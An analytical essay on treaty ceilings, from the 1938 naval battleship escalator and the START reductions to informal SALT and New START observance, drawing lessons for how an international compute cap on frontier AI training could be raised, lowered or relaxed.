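In early 1938, Britain, France and the United States heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, according to Time. On 5 February they asked Japan to say by 20 February whether it was exceeding the treaty's limits. Japan replied on 12 February. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that Japan had refused to give information or assurances, or to discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938).

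Article 25 required evidence of an actual or authorised ship, and the Americans had only reports and a refusal to answer. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. He preferred Article 26, under which the refusal could count as a change of circumstances. But read strictly, that article only let parties change their building programmes, so the 35,000-ton limit would have remained.

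The Americans conceded on procedure. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, suggested telling the other parties that Japan's silence left them no alternative but to accept the reports. The reports were correct about the breach, but their figures were far too low. In November 1937, Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato*, with 18.1-inch guns and a standard displacement of more than 60,000 tons.

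Britain and the United States had given formal notice by 1 April. France said it would not exceed the limit unless another European power did. The consultations then focused on whether to have a limit at all. The United States wanted none, because it did not know what Japan was building. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that at a meeting on 12 April, the British argued that even a high limit was better than no limit. They had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and wanted a figure to offer both countries. The French feared that without a limit, other European navies would build larger ships of every kind.

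Britain preferred a limit of 42,000 tons, according to the New Zealand Herald's *NAVAL RACE* (1938). In May, Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest acceptable figure and agreed to keep the 16-inch limit on guns. When the British pressed for less, Hull replied that the alternative was no limit for anyone, and that Washington had accepted a limit largely because of British arguments.

The three governments signed a protocol setting a limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June, and Britain signed a similar one with Germany the same day. Duff Cooper, the head of the Admiralty, told Parliament that Britain did not intend to exceed 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European powers would do the same, according to Hansard. Italy joined the protocol in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

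### Did the clause prolong the treaty?

The protocol changed only the battleship limit. The parties continued to exchange plans, and the limits on carriers, cruisers and submarines stayed in force. Without Article 25, the United States would have had to accept a battleship limit that its main rival ignored, or leave the treaty. Washington had already warned that it might act independently if the talks took too long. The clause therefore probably prolonged the treaty, though only by 14 months, until war broke out in September 1939.

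But the new battleship limit restrained very little, and it had no effect on Japan. The Americans had set it at the lowest figure they considered adequate for their own needs, and they designed their next battleships, the *Iowa* class, to 45,000 tons. The limit may have stopped them from going higher, since they had originally wanted no limit.

An escalator clause works best when the country outside the treaty limits is much weaker than the parties. In 1930 the outsiders were France and Italy, and Britain could offset anything they were likely to build with a modest increase. By 1936 the outsider was Japan, which had the world's third-largest navy and was the target of most American planning. The parties could use the clause to adjust the ceiling to Japanese building, but they would then be following Japan's decisions instead of limiting them.

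### Building after the limits ended

Some people expect a pause in AI development to lead to a surge once it ends, and they have cited the American navy as a precedent. According to one set of historical figures, the navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold, from 1.96 million in 1940 to 11.27 million in 1945.

This evidence is poor. The figures combine warships with supply ships and active ships with reserve ships, and some entries in the same data are wrong by a factor of about ten. They show no similar surge for most of the other great powers. The United States was also fighting a world war. In July 1940, a month after France fell, Congress authorised 1.3 million tons of new warships, which it would surely have done with or without a treaty.

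The surge was also strongest in aircraft carriers, which the treaties had allowed states to build throughout, rather than in battleships, whose construction they had almost completely stopped. By the end of the war, the United States had completed only ten battleships but about 140 carriers, most of them small escort carriers. Carriers had become more useful because aircraft improved greatly between the wars, and no treaty limited aircraft. This supports the narrower claim that progress in uncapped technology can change what states build when a cap ends.

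Britain's battleships are better evidence of pent-up demand. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed, and three more by the end of July. To replace each of its 15 capital ships after 20 years of service, Britain would have needed to start about ten between 1923 and 1936, but it started none. The five battleships begun in 1937 were a burst of building, but they made up for only about half of the missing construction.

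Ending a compute cap could produce a larger burst of training than the burst of shipbuilding that followed the naval limits. Shipyards and gun factories closed during the naval pause, so production restarted slowly. A limit on training runs would leave data centres in use for customers, and they would keep growing unless the treaty also limited chip production. Once the limit ended, developers could switch existing chips to training within days and apply the methods they had developed in the meantime.

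### Changing the thresholds in the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires only a few parties to consent to a new threshold, so that the coalition can act quickly. The head of the technical body could change a threshold for 30 days, after which the executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve the change. This would be much faster than the three months of consultation in 1938.

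Speed matters most for lowering a threshold, for example after someone discovers a much more efficient training method. A mistaken cut that the council reversed after 30 days would do little lasting harm, but a mistaken increase could allow someone to train a model that would still exist after the threshold came down again. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s working at half their theoretical speed perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times the draft's ceiling. A drafter could therefore let the technical head lower thresholds alone but require the council's approval before any increase.

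An escalator clause like Article 25 would also suit this agreement badly. The naval limits were partly meant to preserve a balance, so a larger American battleship could offset a larger Japanese one. The compute cap is meant to prevent danger from the AI systems themselves, so building a second system in response to an outsider's would add to the danger. The draft agreement instead relies on sanctions and on denying chips to states outside it, with direct disruption of a project if necessary. Allowing parties to match an outsider would make sense only if they worried more about falling behind than about AI itself.

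The 1938 dispute over evidence arose because Article 25 depended on proof of a ship that Japan was hiding. A compute treaty could instead treat a refusal to answer a formal inquiry within a set time as grounds for consultation or closer inspection, without requiring proof of a forbidden training run.

### Conditions for relaxing a cap

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when governments should raise a compute limit because the danger has fallen. He assumes a cap like the one in the draft agreement, with China and the members of NATO as signatories and some weaker states outside. He reviews earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits could end. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

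Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of importance, they are:

- accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the risks have really been addressed, even if companies try to satisfy it artificially
- preservation of sovereignty, so that governments keep a plausible way out and have less reason to cheat
- verifiability, so that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met
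- precedent in earlier agreements.

His ratings show why no single condition is satisfactory:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all parties must consent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
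| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final years preparing to expand, and lobbyists would know when to press for an end to the cap. If the decision depended on AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage them. Progress in safety is the criterion closest to what matters, but governments may disagree with the experts who assess it, and researchers have not agreed on a sufficient test. One possible test is whether paid testers can make a model produce harmful output. In a study that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on one system and none broke it on all ten test cases, but after the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people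 did so within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions, which would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The plan borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties promised research first and adopted binding cuts later, except that the compute limit would apply from the start. This gives governments time to learn, but it leaves the hardest question for later negotiations, so Finke could not rate the plan for accuracy or verifiability. A party that wanted the cap to end could also refuse every proposed condition.

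A party could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when construction began would no longer be bound by the time the data centre was finished. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had shorter notice periods.

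The calculation assumes a limit so high that a training run requires a very large new data centre. At the draft agreement's ceiling, a run needs only about 1,000 H100s for a few weeks, and an outside state could put those chips in an existing building. Four months' notice would then be too long to keep the parties ahead, but a shorter period would leave the other parties almost no time to persuade one that wants to leave to stay.

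Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty. But that treaty did let a party leave, after a minimum term of more than 13 years and with two years' notice. The long notice helped somewhat, because it kept the limits in force while the powers negotiated a replacement. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the London conference opened almost a year later, and the remaining powers signed a new treaty nine months before the old limits expired. With four months' notice, the limits would have ended before the conference began.

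## Lowering a ceiling in steps: from START I to New START

The naval powers raised a ceiling in 1938 because a rival had ignored it. A compute cap would usually have to move down. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that governments would have to lower the cap once better methods let developers train a dangerous model below it. The longest record of states lowering a ceiling comes from the four nuclear treaties that the United States signed with the Soviet Union and then Russia.

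| Treaty | Time to negotiate | Signed | In force | Warheads for each side | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | Nine years | July 1991 | December 1994 | 6,000 | December 2001 |
| START II | About a year | January 1993 | Never | 3,000–3,500 | January 2003, later December 2007 |
| Moscow Treaty | About five months | May 2002 | June 2003 | 1,700–2,200 | December 2012 |
| New START | One year | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1,550 | February 2018 |

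### START I

In *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee regarding the Moscow Treaty*, Defense Secretary Rumsfeld (2002) complained that START I ran to 700 pages and took nine years to negotiate. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet Union had walked out of the talks when the United States deployed intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and negotiations restarted only in 1985. The Soviet collapse then delayed the treaty's entry into force until December 1994, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had inherited Soviet missiles and had to join.

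Each side had between 10,000 and 12,000 warheads in 1991, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* lowers the ceilings in three phases, which ended 36, 60 and 84 months after entry into force:

| Deadline | Missiles and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

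The phases let each government see the other's cuts before making deeper ones itself, and they allowed time for demolition. To remove a silo from the count, a government had to blow it up to a depth of at least six metres or dig it out to eight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) records that the Soviet Union promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years. The total of 154 was half of the SS-18 force.

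In the treaty's first seven years, the United States carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

### START II and missile defence

START II came quickly because it used START I's definitions and inspections. It would have cut each side to 4,250 warheads by December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)*, and then to 3,500 or fewer. It also banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which were the core of Russia's force.

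The US Senate approved START II in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4, but the Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000. The parliament postponed one vote after American and British air strikes on Iraq and another after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*. Woolf and Goldman (2001) explain in *Arms Control after START II* that many Russian deputies saw the treaty as leverage because Washington so clearly wanted it.

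When the parliament did approve START II, it required the United States to first approve a set of 1997 agreements, some of which clarified the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricting missile defences. Russia cared about defences because they matter more as missile forces shrink. Suppose a surprise attack destroys nine-tenths of a country's warheads, and the attacker's defences can stop 100 of the rest. A country that began with 6,000 warheads could still land 500, but one that began with 1,000 could land none.

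President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, where many members opposed the ABM Treaty and would probably have rejected them. In December 2001 President Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls the declaration more symbolic than substantive, since the treaty had never taken effect and was unlikely to.

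The deadlock also held up START III. Clinton and Yeltsin had outlined a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads for it in 1997, but the Clinton administration would not open formal negotiations until START II was in force. Congress meanwhile barred the president from taking American forces below START I levels. Supporters of this law hoped it would push Russia to ratify START II, but in practice it made the United States keep weapons that the treaty would have removed.

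### The Moscow Treaty

Bush wanted to cut warheads without a treaty and thought a handshake would be enough. Putin wanted a binding document with START I's counting and elimination rules. According to Woolf (2008), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, the talks ran from January to May 2002 and produced the binding document Russia wanted, with the content the United States wanted. Two senior senators, Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, had also insisted that significant limits on American warheads required a treaty.

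The 2002 Moscow Treaty was three pages long. It did not define the warheads it limited, set interim levels, or require either side to destroy anything. The United States counted only "operationally deployed" warheads. Woolf estimates that under START I's counting rules, the planned U.S. force would have totaled nearly 4,000 warheads instead of 2,200.

The Moscow Treaty had no verification measures of its own and relied on START I's inspections, although START I was due to expire three years before the deadline for meeting the Moscow Treaty's limit. The Moscow Treaty would expire on the day of that deadline, 31 December 2012, so either side could lawfully have exceeded 2,200 warheads the next day. The limit never applied, because New START replaced the treaty in February 2011.

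### New START

Presidents Obama and Medvedev set their goals for the treaty in April 2009 and signed it a year later. By July 2009 they had narrowed the warhead limit to between 1,500 and 1,675. The final text allowed 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

New START kept START I's inspections and data exchanges in a simpler form and, like the Moscow Treaty, let each side choose its own mix of weapons. It also largely avoided the dispute over missile defense that kept START II from taking effect. Its only restriction on missile defense was a ban on converting missile launchers to fire interceptors, which the United States had no plans to do. The Senate held more than 20 hearings and approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

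The negotiators had much to build on, but they missed their own deadline. START I expired in December 2009, and for the next 14 months neither country had a right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

### Did the treaties cause the cuts?

Rumsfeld told the Senate that the United States would have made the Moscow Treaty's cuts "regardless of what Russia did with its arsenal". He described the treaty as a record of decisions both presidents had already announced. He also argued that long negotiations delay cuts because each side keeps weapons it does not need as bargaining chips. The long wait for START II supports this argument.

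Russia had even less choice about cutting its arsenal. Woolf and Goldman report that in 2001 most of its strategic weapons were 20 to 30 years old and would soon exceed their planned service lives. Some Russian experts expected the country to have as few as 1,000 reliable warheads within ten years, with or without a treaty. Putin told parliament that START II's extended timetable matched the missiles' existing retirement schedule.

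New START followed the same pattern. Kristensen (2018), in *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect*, reports that between 2011 and 2018 the United States cut its deployed warheads by 450, to 1,350, while Russia cut only 93, to 1,444. Russia therefore started with 1,537, already below the ceiling. But Kristensen also finds that Russia had to take warheads off some missiles to meet the deadline, so the treaty did limit its force as new missiles entered service.

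START I is the most likely of these treaties to have caused cuts, because it required both sides to destroy launchers on a schedule, under inspection. The later treaties mostly recorded reductions that the parties wanted, but a verified record was still useful because neither government had to guess how much the other had cut.

Several conditions made these reductions unusually easy. Both countries had far more warheads than they needed once the Cold War ended, and better relations made the surplus seem a burden. After 1994 they also had a working inspection system, which later negotiators could simplify. The cuts were partly reversible, because no treaty required either side to destroy the warheads it removed. Kristensen estimated that the deployed warheads the two countries declared in 2018 were only about a third of their stockpiles.

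### How fast the ceilings fell

START I's ceiling of 6,000 warheads applied from December 2001 and New START's ceiling of 1,550 from February 2018. Over those 16.2 years, the yearly rate of decline was:

1 − (1,550 / 6,000)^(1/16.2) ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent

START I and New START counted warheads differently, especially those on bombers, so comparing their ceilings gives only a rough measure of disarmament. START I allowed 4,900 warheads on missiles alone, and nearly all of New START's 1,550 were on missiles. Comparing those two figures gives a reduction of about 7 per cent a year.

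The problem does not arise within START I, because one set of rules covered all its phases. Between the first deadline and the last, the ceiling fell by an average of 10 per cent a year. It fell fastest, by 13 per cent a year, when it dropped from 7,950 to 6,000 in two years.

A compute cap would have to fall much faster than the warhead ceiling did. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the cap must drop to a sixth of its old value to keep the permitted capability constant. At that rate, it would need to fall in nine months by the same proportion as the ceiling fell in 16 years.

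Compute caps have an advantage over arms limits because lowering them does not require anyone to demolish anything. A lower limit on training runs could apply the day after governments agreed on it, whereas the START I reductions took seven years, partly because silos are hard to remove.

### Renegotiating a cap by treaty

Agreeing on a number would still take time. The Moscow Treaty, the quickest of the four to conclude, took about 17 months from the first talks to entry into force. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would rise about 13-fold in that time, and 27-fold over the 22 months that New START took.

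Negotiators who expect to revise the cap every two years could allow for this by setting it 36 times below the level they consider dangerous, so that it is still safe when the two years end. But that would forbid many harmless runs at first, and the margin would run out if the next round of talks stalled. A cap left unchanged for the five years of the agreement Finke proposes would become nearly 7,800 times weaker. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed limit.

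START I's limits did not weaken during the nine years that START II went unratified, because 6,000 warheads were no more destructive in 2002 than in 1993. But if a dispute over some other technology held up a compute treaty for even one year, the ceiling would in effect rise sixfold.

### Lowering it by formula or by a standing body

START I's phased schedule is one way to avoid repeated negotiation. Legislatures approved all the phases once, and each lower ceiling then applied automatically. A compute treaty could likewise lower its cap by 14 per cent a month, which compounds to about 83 per cent a year.

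The difficulty is choosing how fast to lower the cap. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to sixtyfold. The highest estimates are for matching an existing model. The table shows the largest run permitted after three years, converted into its equivalent with today's methods, under a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by 83 per cent a year.

| Actual yearly gain | Cut needed each year | Largest run after three years, in today's terms |
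|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 | 83% | 10^24 FLOP |
| 60 | 98% | 10^27 FLOP |

If the true gain were threefold, the schedule would make the cap eight times stricter than its drafters intended. If it were sixtyfold, the cap would be a thousand times too loose. A formula could instead adjust the cap to measured efficiency, perhaps using a reference model that inspectors retrain with the latest approved methods. But developers would then have a reason to withhold their best methods from the test, since every measured improvement would lower their cap.

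Unlike a formula, a standing body could use judgement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. The paper notes that this leaves open how experts would choose the new threshold, and suggests calibrating it against tests of what models can do.

The nuclear treaties never delegated that much authority. START I's joint commission could settle disputes and agree on measures to make the treaty work better, but changing a ceiling required an amendment ratified by both countries. Biden and Helms's demand in 2002 suggests that the Senate would resist letting an international body rewrite American obligations every month. The Senate might accept a body that could act only within a range it had approved in advance.

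In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a proposed change fails unless the executive council's members agree. If the cap has to keep falling, this rule favours whichever member wants a looser limit. Drafters could reverse the default, so that the cap falls on schedule unless the council agrees to stop it.

No voting rule can replace the continuing consent of the strongest parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building treaty controls into AI chips, expects states to renegotiate its thresholds continuously. A country that makes its own chips could start producing them without the controls.

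Slowing the gain in efficiency would make any of these methods easier. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The cap itself might also slow some research. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* projects that, if past trends continue, the median innovation that needs substantial computation will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028. But even if the yearly gain in efficiency fell from sixfold to 2.4-fold, the cap would still have to drop by almost 60 per cent a year. Cuts of 8 per cent a year, the pace of the nuclear treaties, would be enough only if efficiency rose by no more than about 9 per cent a year.

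## What kept ceilings in force: budgets and informal observance

A ceiling lasts only while the parties want to observe it. In the 1920s, governments wanted to observe them because battleships were ruinously expensive. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept to several ceilings for years though no treaty in force required it, each on condition that the other did the same.

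### The cost of battleships in 1921

President Harding took office in 1921 wanting to finish the large fleet that Woodrow Wilson had begun. Wilson had warned that the United States would have to arm itself if it stayed out of the League of Nations, and Senator William Borah of Idaho, who had led the fight against the League, wanted to prove him wrong. Borah introduced a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference at which naval spending would be "substantially reduced". Congress adopted it overwhelmingly, which forced Harding to act, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

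Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and Britain owed the United States large war debts. Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that if Britain entered a naval building race, the Americans would demand harsh repayment terms. Even newspapers that usually supported the navy campaigned against new battleships.

Japan was under the greatest strain. Its naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, while the economy contracted by more than 8 per cent in a year. Tomosaburō Katō, the navy minister who had won approval for the building programme, admitted that the country could not keep up the pace. Prime Minister Korekiyo Takahashi wanted the money for infrastructure and education.

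The United States could best afford an arms race, and Harding privately told a journalist that it would enter one if the other powers refused to settle. But Congress was reluctant to pay for one. Secretary of State Hughes conceded the limit on Pacific bases partly because he thought Congress would never fund the bases in peacetime, as The National Interest explains.

### The Depression and the treaty of 1930

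The London conference opened in January 1930, three months after the Wall Street crash. The powers extended the halt in battleship building for five years, avoiding the cost of replacements that would otherwise have begun in 1931. Japan's government had just returned the yen to the gold standard and was cutting spending to keep it there, so it had a strong reason to accept the treaty over the navy's objections.

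Congress kept the American navy below the treaty's limits. By 1933 the navy had about two-thirds of its permitted strength in modern ships, while Japan's had nearly all of its share.

Then the Depression became a reason to build. In June 1933 President Roosevelt allotted $238 million of public works money to warships, partly to employ shipyard workers. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 turned the treaty ceilings into a target by authorising the navy to build up to them and to replace ships as they aged, though Congress still had to vote the money each year.

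The change was sharper in Japan. The government left the gold standard in December 1931, and Takahashi, now finance minister, borrowed heavily to revive the economy, with much of the money going to the army and navy. When he later tried to hold military spending down, rebellious army officers murdered him in February 1936, six weeks after Japan walked out of the second London conference. By then neither government valued a smaller fleet mainly for the money it saved.

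### Savings from SALT and START

The 1972 agreements saved money most clearly on missile defence. The United States had planned to build defences at twelve sites. The ABM Treaty allowed two, and the limit fell to one in 1974. The Americans finished only one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976. The freeze on launchers saved much less, because it didn't stop any American programme.

The Carter administration argued that the United States would have to spend billions more on its nuclear forces without SALT II. But Carter approved the costly MX missile the same month he signed the treaty, and later in 1979 he promised larger defence budgets, partly to win over senators.

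Six months after signing START I, President George H. W. Bush cancelled a small mobile missile, stopped production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft and announced defence cuts that he said would save another $50 billion over five years. The treaty required none of these decisions and was not yet in force. The Soviet Union's dissolution a month earlier explains them better. START also added costs, including inspections and the American money that helped former Soviet states demolish their missiles.

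The largest savings that can fairly be credited to the treaties therefore came from unfinished weapons, namely the battleships of 1922 and the missile defences of 1972.

### AI spending in 2026

A compute cap agreed early could likewise stop data centres from being built. But governments paid for battleships out of taxes and got no income from them. Private companies pay for most AI data centres, spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and expect to make a profit from customers.

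Giving up chips already installed would be expensive. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips. At about $31,000 each, the price Scher and colleagues used for an H100, these would have cost almost $450 billion, though this is a rough figure because the projection mixes chips of different prices. Cutting the American stock to China's projected level would remove about $300 billion worth of chips. Their owners would expect compensation, whereas the governments of 1922 owned the ships they scrapped.

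Some groups might still welcome a cap as a saving. A company that keeps spending only because its rivals do could benefit from a limit on all of them, much as the three navies did. Investors who doubt that the data centres will pay for themselves might also support a cap, as might people who live near them or share their electricity supply. A government that subsidises chip production could also save money, so China's treasury probably has a stronger budget motive than America's.

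Chip makers, construction firms and cloud companies would lose business, and governments would lose tax revenue. The draft agreement's limit on each training run would save much less than a limit on chips, because companies could still build data centres for serving customers. No finance ministry today has as strong a reason to want a compute cap as Japan's had to want a naval treaty in 1921. Finance ministries would have a stronger reason if AI investment lost money and governments had to rescue the investors.

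### SALT I and SALT II without a treaty in force

The SALT I Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, while the two countries were still negotiating its successor. Shortly before, each government had announced that it would keep to the limits as long as the other did. Neither statement was legally binding, but both countries observed the agreement for longer after it expired than while it was in force. A memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that American officials were still checking their plans against it after May 1986. They expected new submarines to bring the United States up to the SALT I limit again in mid-1989 unless the navy retired more old ones.

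The two governments treated the unratified SALT II similarly. President Carter said in 1980 that the United States would comply if the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar promise, according to the Atomic Archive. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty as "fatally flawed" (Los Angeles Times, 1986), but in office he decided not to undercut either SALT agreement while the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In his *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986), he explained that he had wanted a climate in which the START talks could succeed.

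Informal observance kept both sides from adding much to their forces, but it did not bring about the reductions in SALT II. The treaty would have required each side to reduce to 2,250 missiles and bombers by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 when it signed and did not make the reduction, since the treaty was not in force.

The United States did have to dismantle some submarines. Each new Ohio-class submarine had 24 tubes for MIRVed missiles, and each older one had 16. SALT II allowed 1,200 MIRVed missiles in all:

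| Ohio-class submarines at sea | Land-based missiles | Tubes on older submarines | Tubes on Ohio class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, mid-1985 | 550 | 496 | 144 | 1,190 |
| Seven, with no retirement | 550 | 496 | 168 | 1,214 |
| Seven, with one older submarine retired | 550 | 480 | 168 | 1,198 |
| Eight, with two more retired | 550 | 448 | 192 | 1,190 |

In June 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle an older submarine when the seventh Ohio-class boat put to sea, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1985). In May 1986 he decided to retire two more. He gave up little by doing so, because the navy had long planned to retire both when their reactor cores ran out. Refuelling them would also have taken money from a tight budget, according to another statement at the Reagan Library (1986).

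Later retirements would have been more painful. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, which opposed unconditional observance, estimated that the United States would have to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads on MIRVed missiles by 1991, and that the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 558 missiles, only 112 of them MIRVed. These figures are hard to compare because one counts warheads and the other counts missiles, but they show why conservatives thought the bargain was getting worse.

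### The 131st bomber

Reagan said he was ending observance because the Soviet Union had cheated. His administration objected to the SS-25 missile and the encoding of test data, and it also accused the Soviet Union of breaking SALT I by using leftover facilities at former SS-7 missile sites. On 27 May 1986 he announced that future decisions on American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. Retiring the two submarines would keep the United States in "technical observance" for a few more months, according to a fact sheet at the Reagan Library (1986).

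SALT II set a combined ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The United States had 1,190 of the missiles, which left room for 130 of the bombers. On 28 November 1986 it exceeded the ceiling when the 131st bomber landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. Retiring one more old submarine would have kept the total within the limit. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* had set out a plan for the deployment that deliberately ended observance.

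Gorbachev called the decision a "major mistake" that would make new agreements harder to reach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. The feared surge did not follow, and the Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records that the Americans had already assured Soviet officials in July that, unless the threat changed significantly, they would not deploy more missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union did. This promise replaced a fixed ceiling with a relative one. The START talks continued, and both governments signed the treaty less than five years later.

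### New START from suspension to expiry

When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he blamed American support for Ukraine. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, according to Isachenkov (2023) in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*. Russia soon clarified that it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

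Russia had promised to stay within the limits, but the United States could no longer confirm that it did. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the previous year.

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries observe New START's main limits for one more year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that nuclear experts should instead work on a "new, improved and modernized Treaty", according to the Reuters report *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026), published in the Cyprus Mail.

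The next day, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the treaty could not legally be extended again (*Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, 2026). That was correct, but it did not answer Putin's proposal for a political pledge like those of 1977.

A better argument for refusing, made in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), is that Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty in 2023, so the United States would have been binding itself alone while China's arsenal grew. On the other side, Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could get ahead in a race to load extra warheads onto existing missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites an estimate that Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent this way.

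### The reported handshake

On the day New START expired, Axios's *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi were close to an understanding that both countries would observe the limits for at least six months while they discussed a new treaty. Two sources cautioned that the presidents still had to approve the understanding, and an American official said it could only be a "handshake".

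Officials then contradicted each other. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed an understanding that talks should begin soon, but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension", according to Fortune (2026). Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Between those two statements, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, as Liang reports. The United States had not publicly matched this conditional promise.

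Little had changed by the end of the year. In September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday". DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, added that there was no sign of extra deployments by either country, but gave no source.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that China, when asked to stop its build-up, wanted to know whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points to a possible opening in Xi's published statement, which did not repeat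 China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

### What informal observance needed

The SALT limits were well suited to informal observance because each government could check them by satellite without the other's cooperation. Both sides had also already accepted the detailed definitions in the texts, and the joint commission still met.

New START's main ceiling was on warheads, which satellites can't count. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) observe that Putin's offer kept the treaty's numbers without its definitions or verification, so each side could decide for itself what counted as deployed. They expect that American submarines could go to sea with more warheads without the Russians knowing. The navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each Ohio-class submarine to comply with the treaty, and Lewis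 believes it could reopen them fairly easily.

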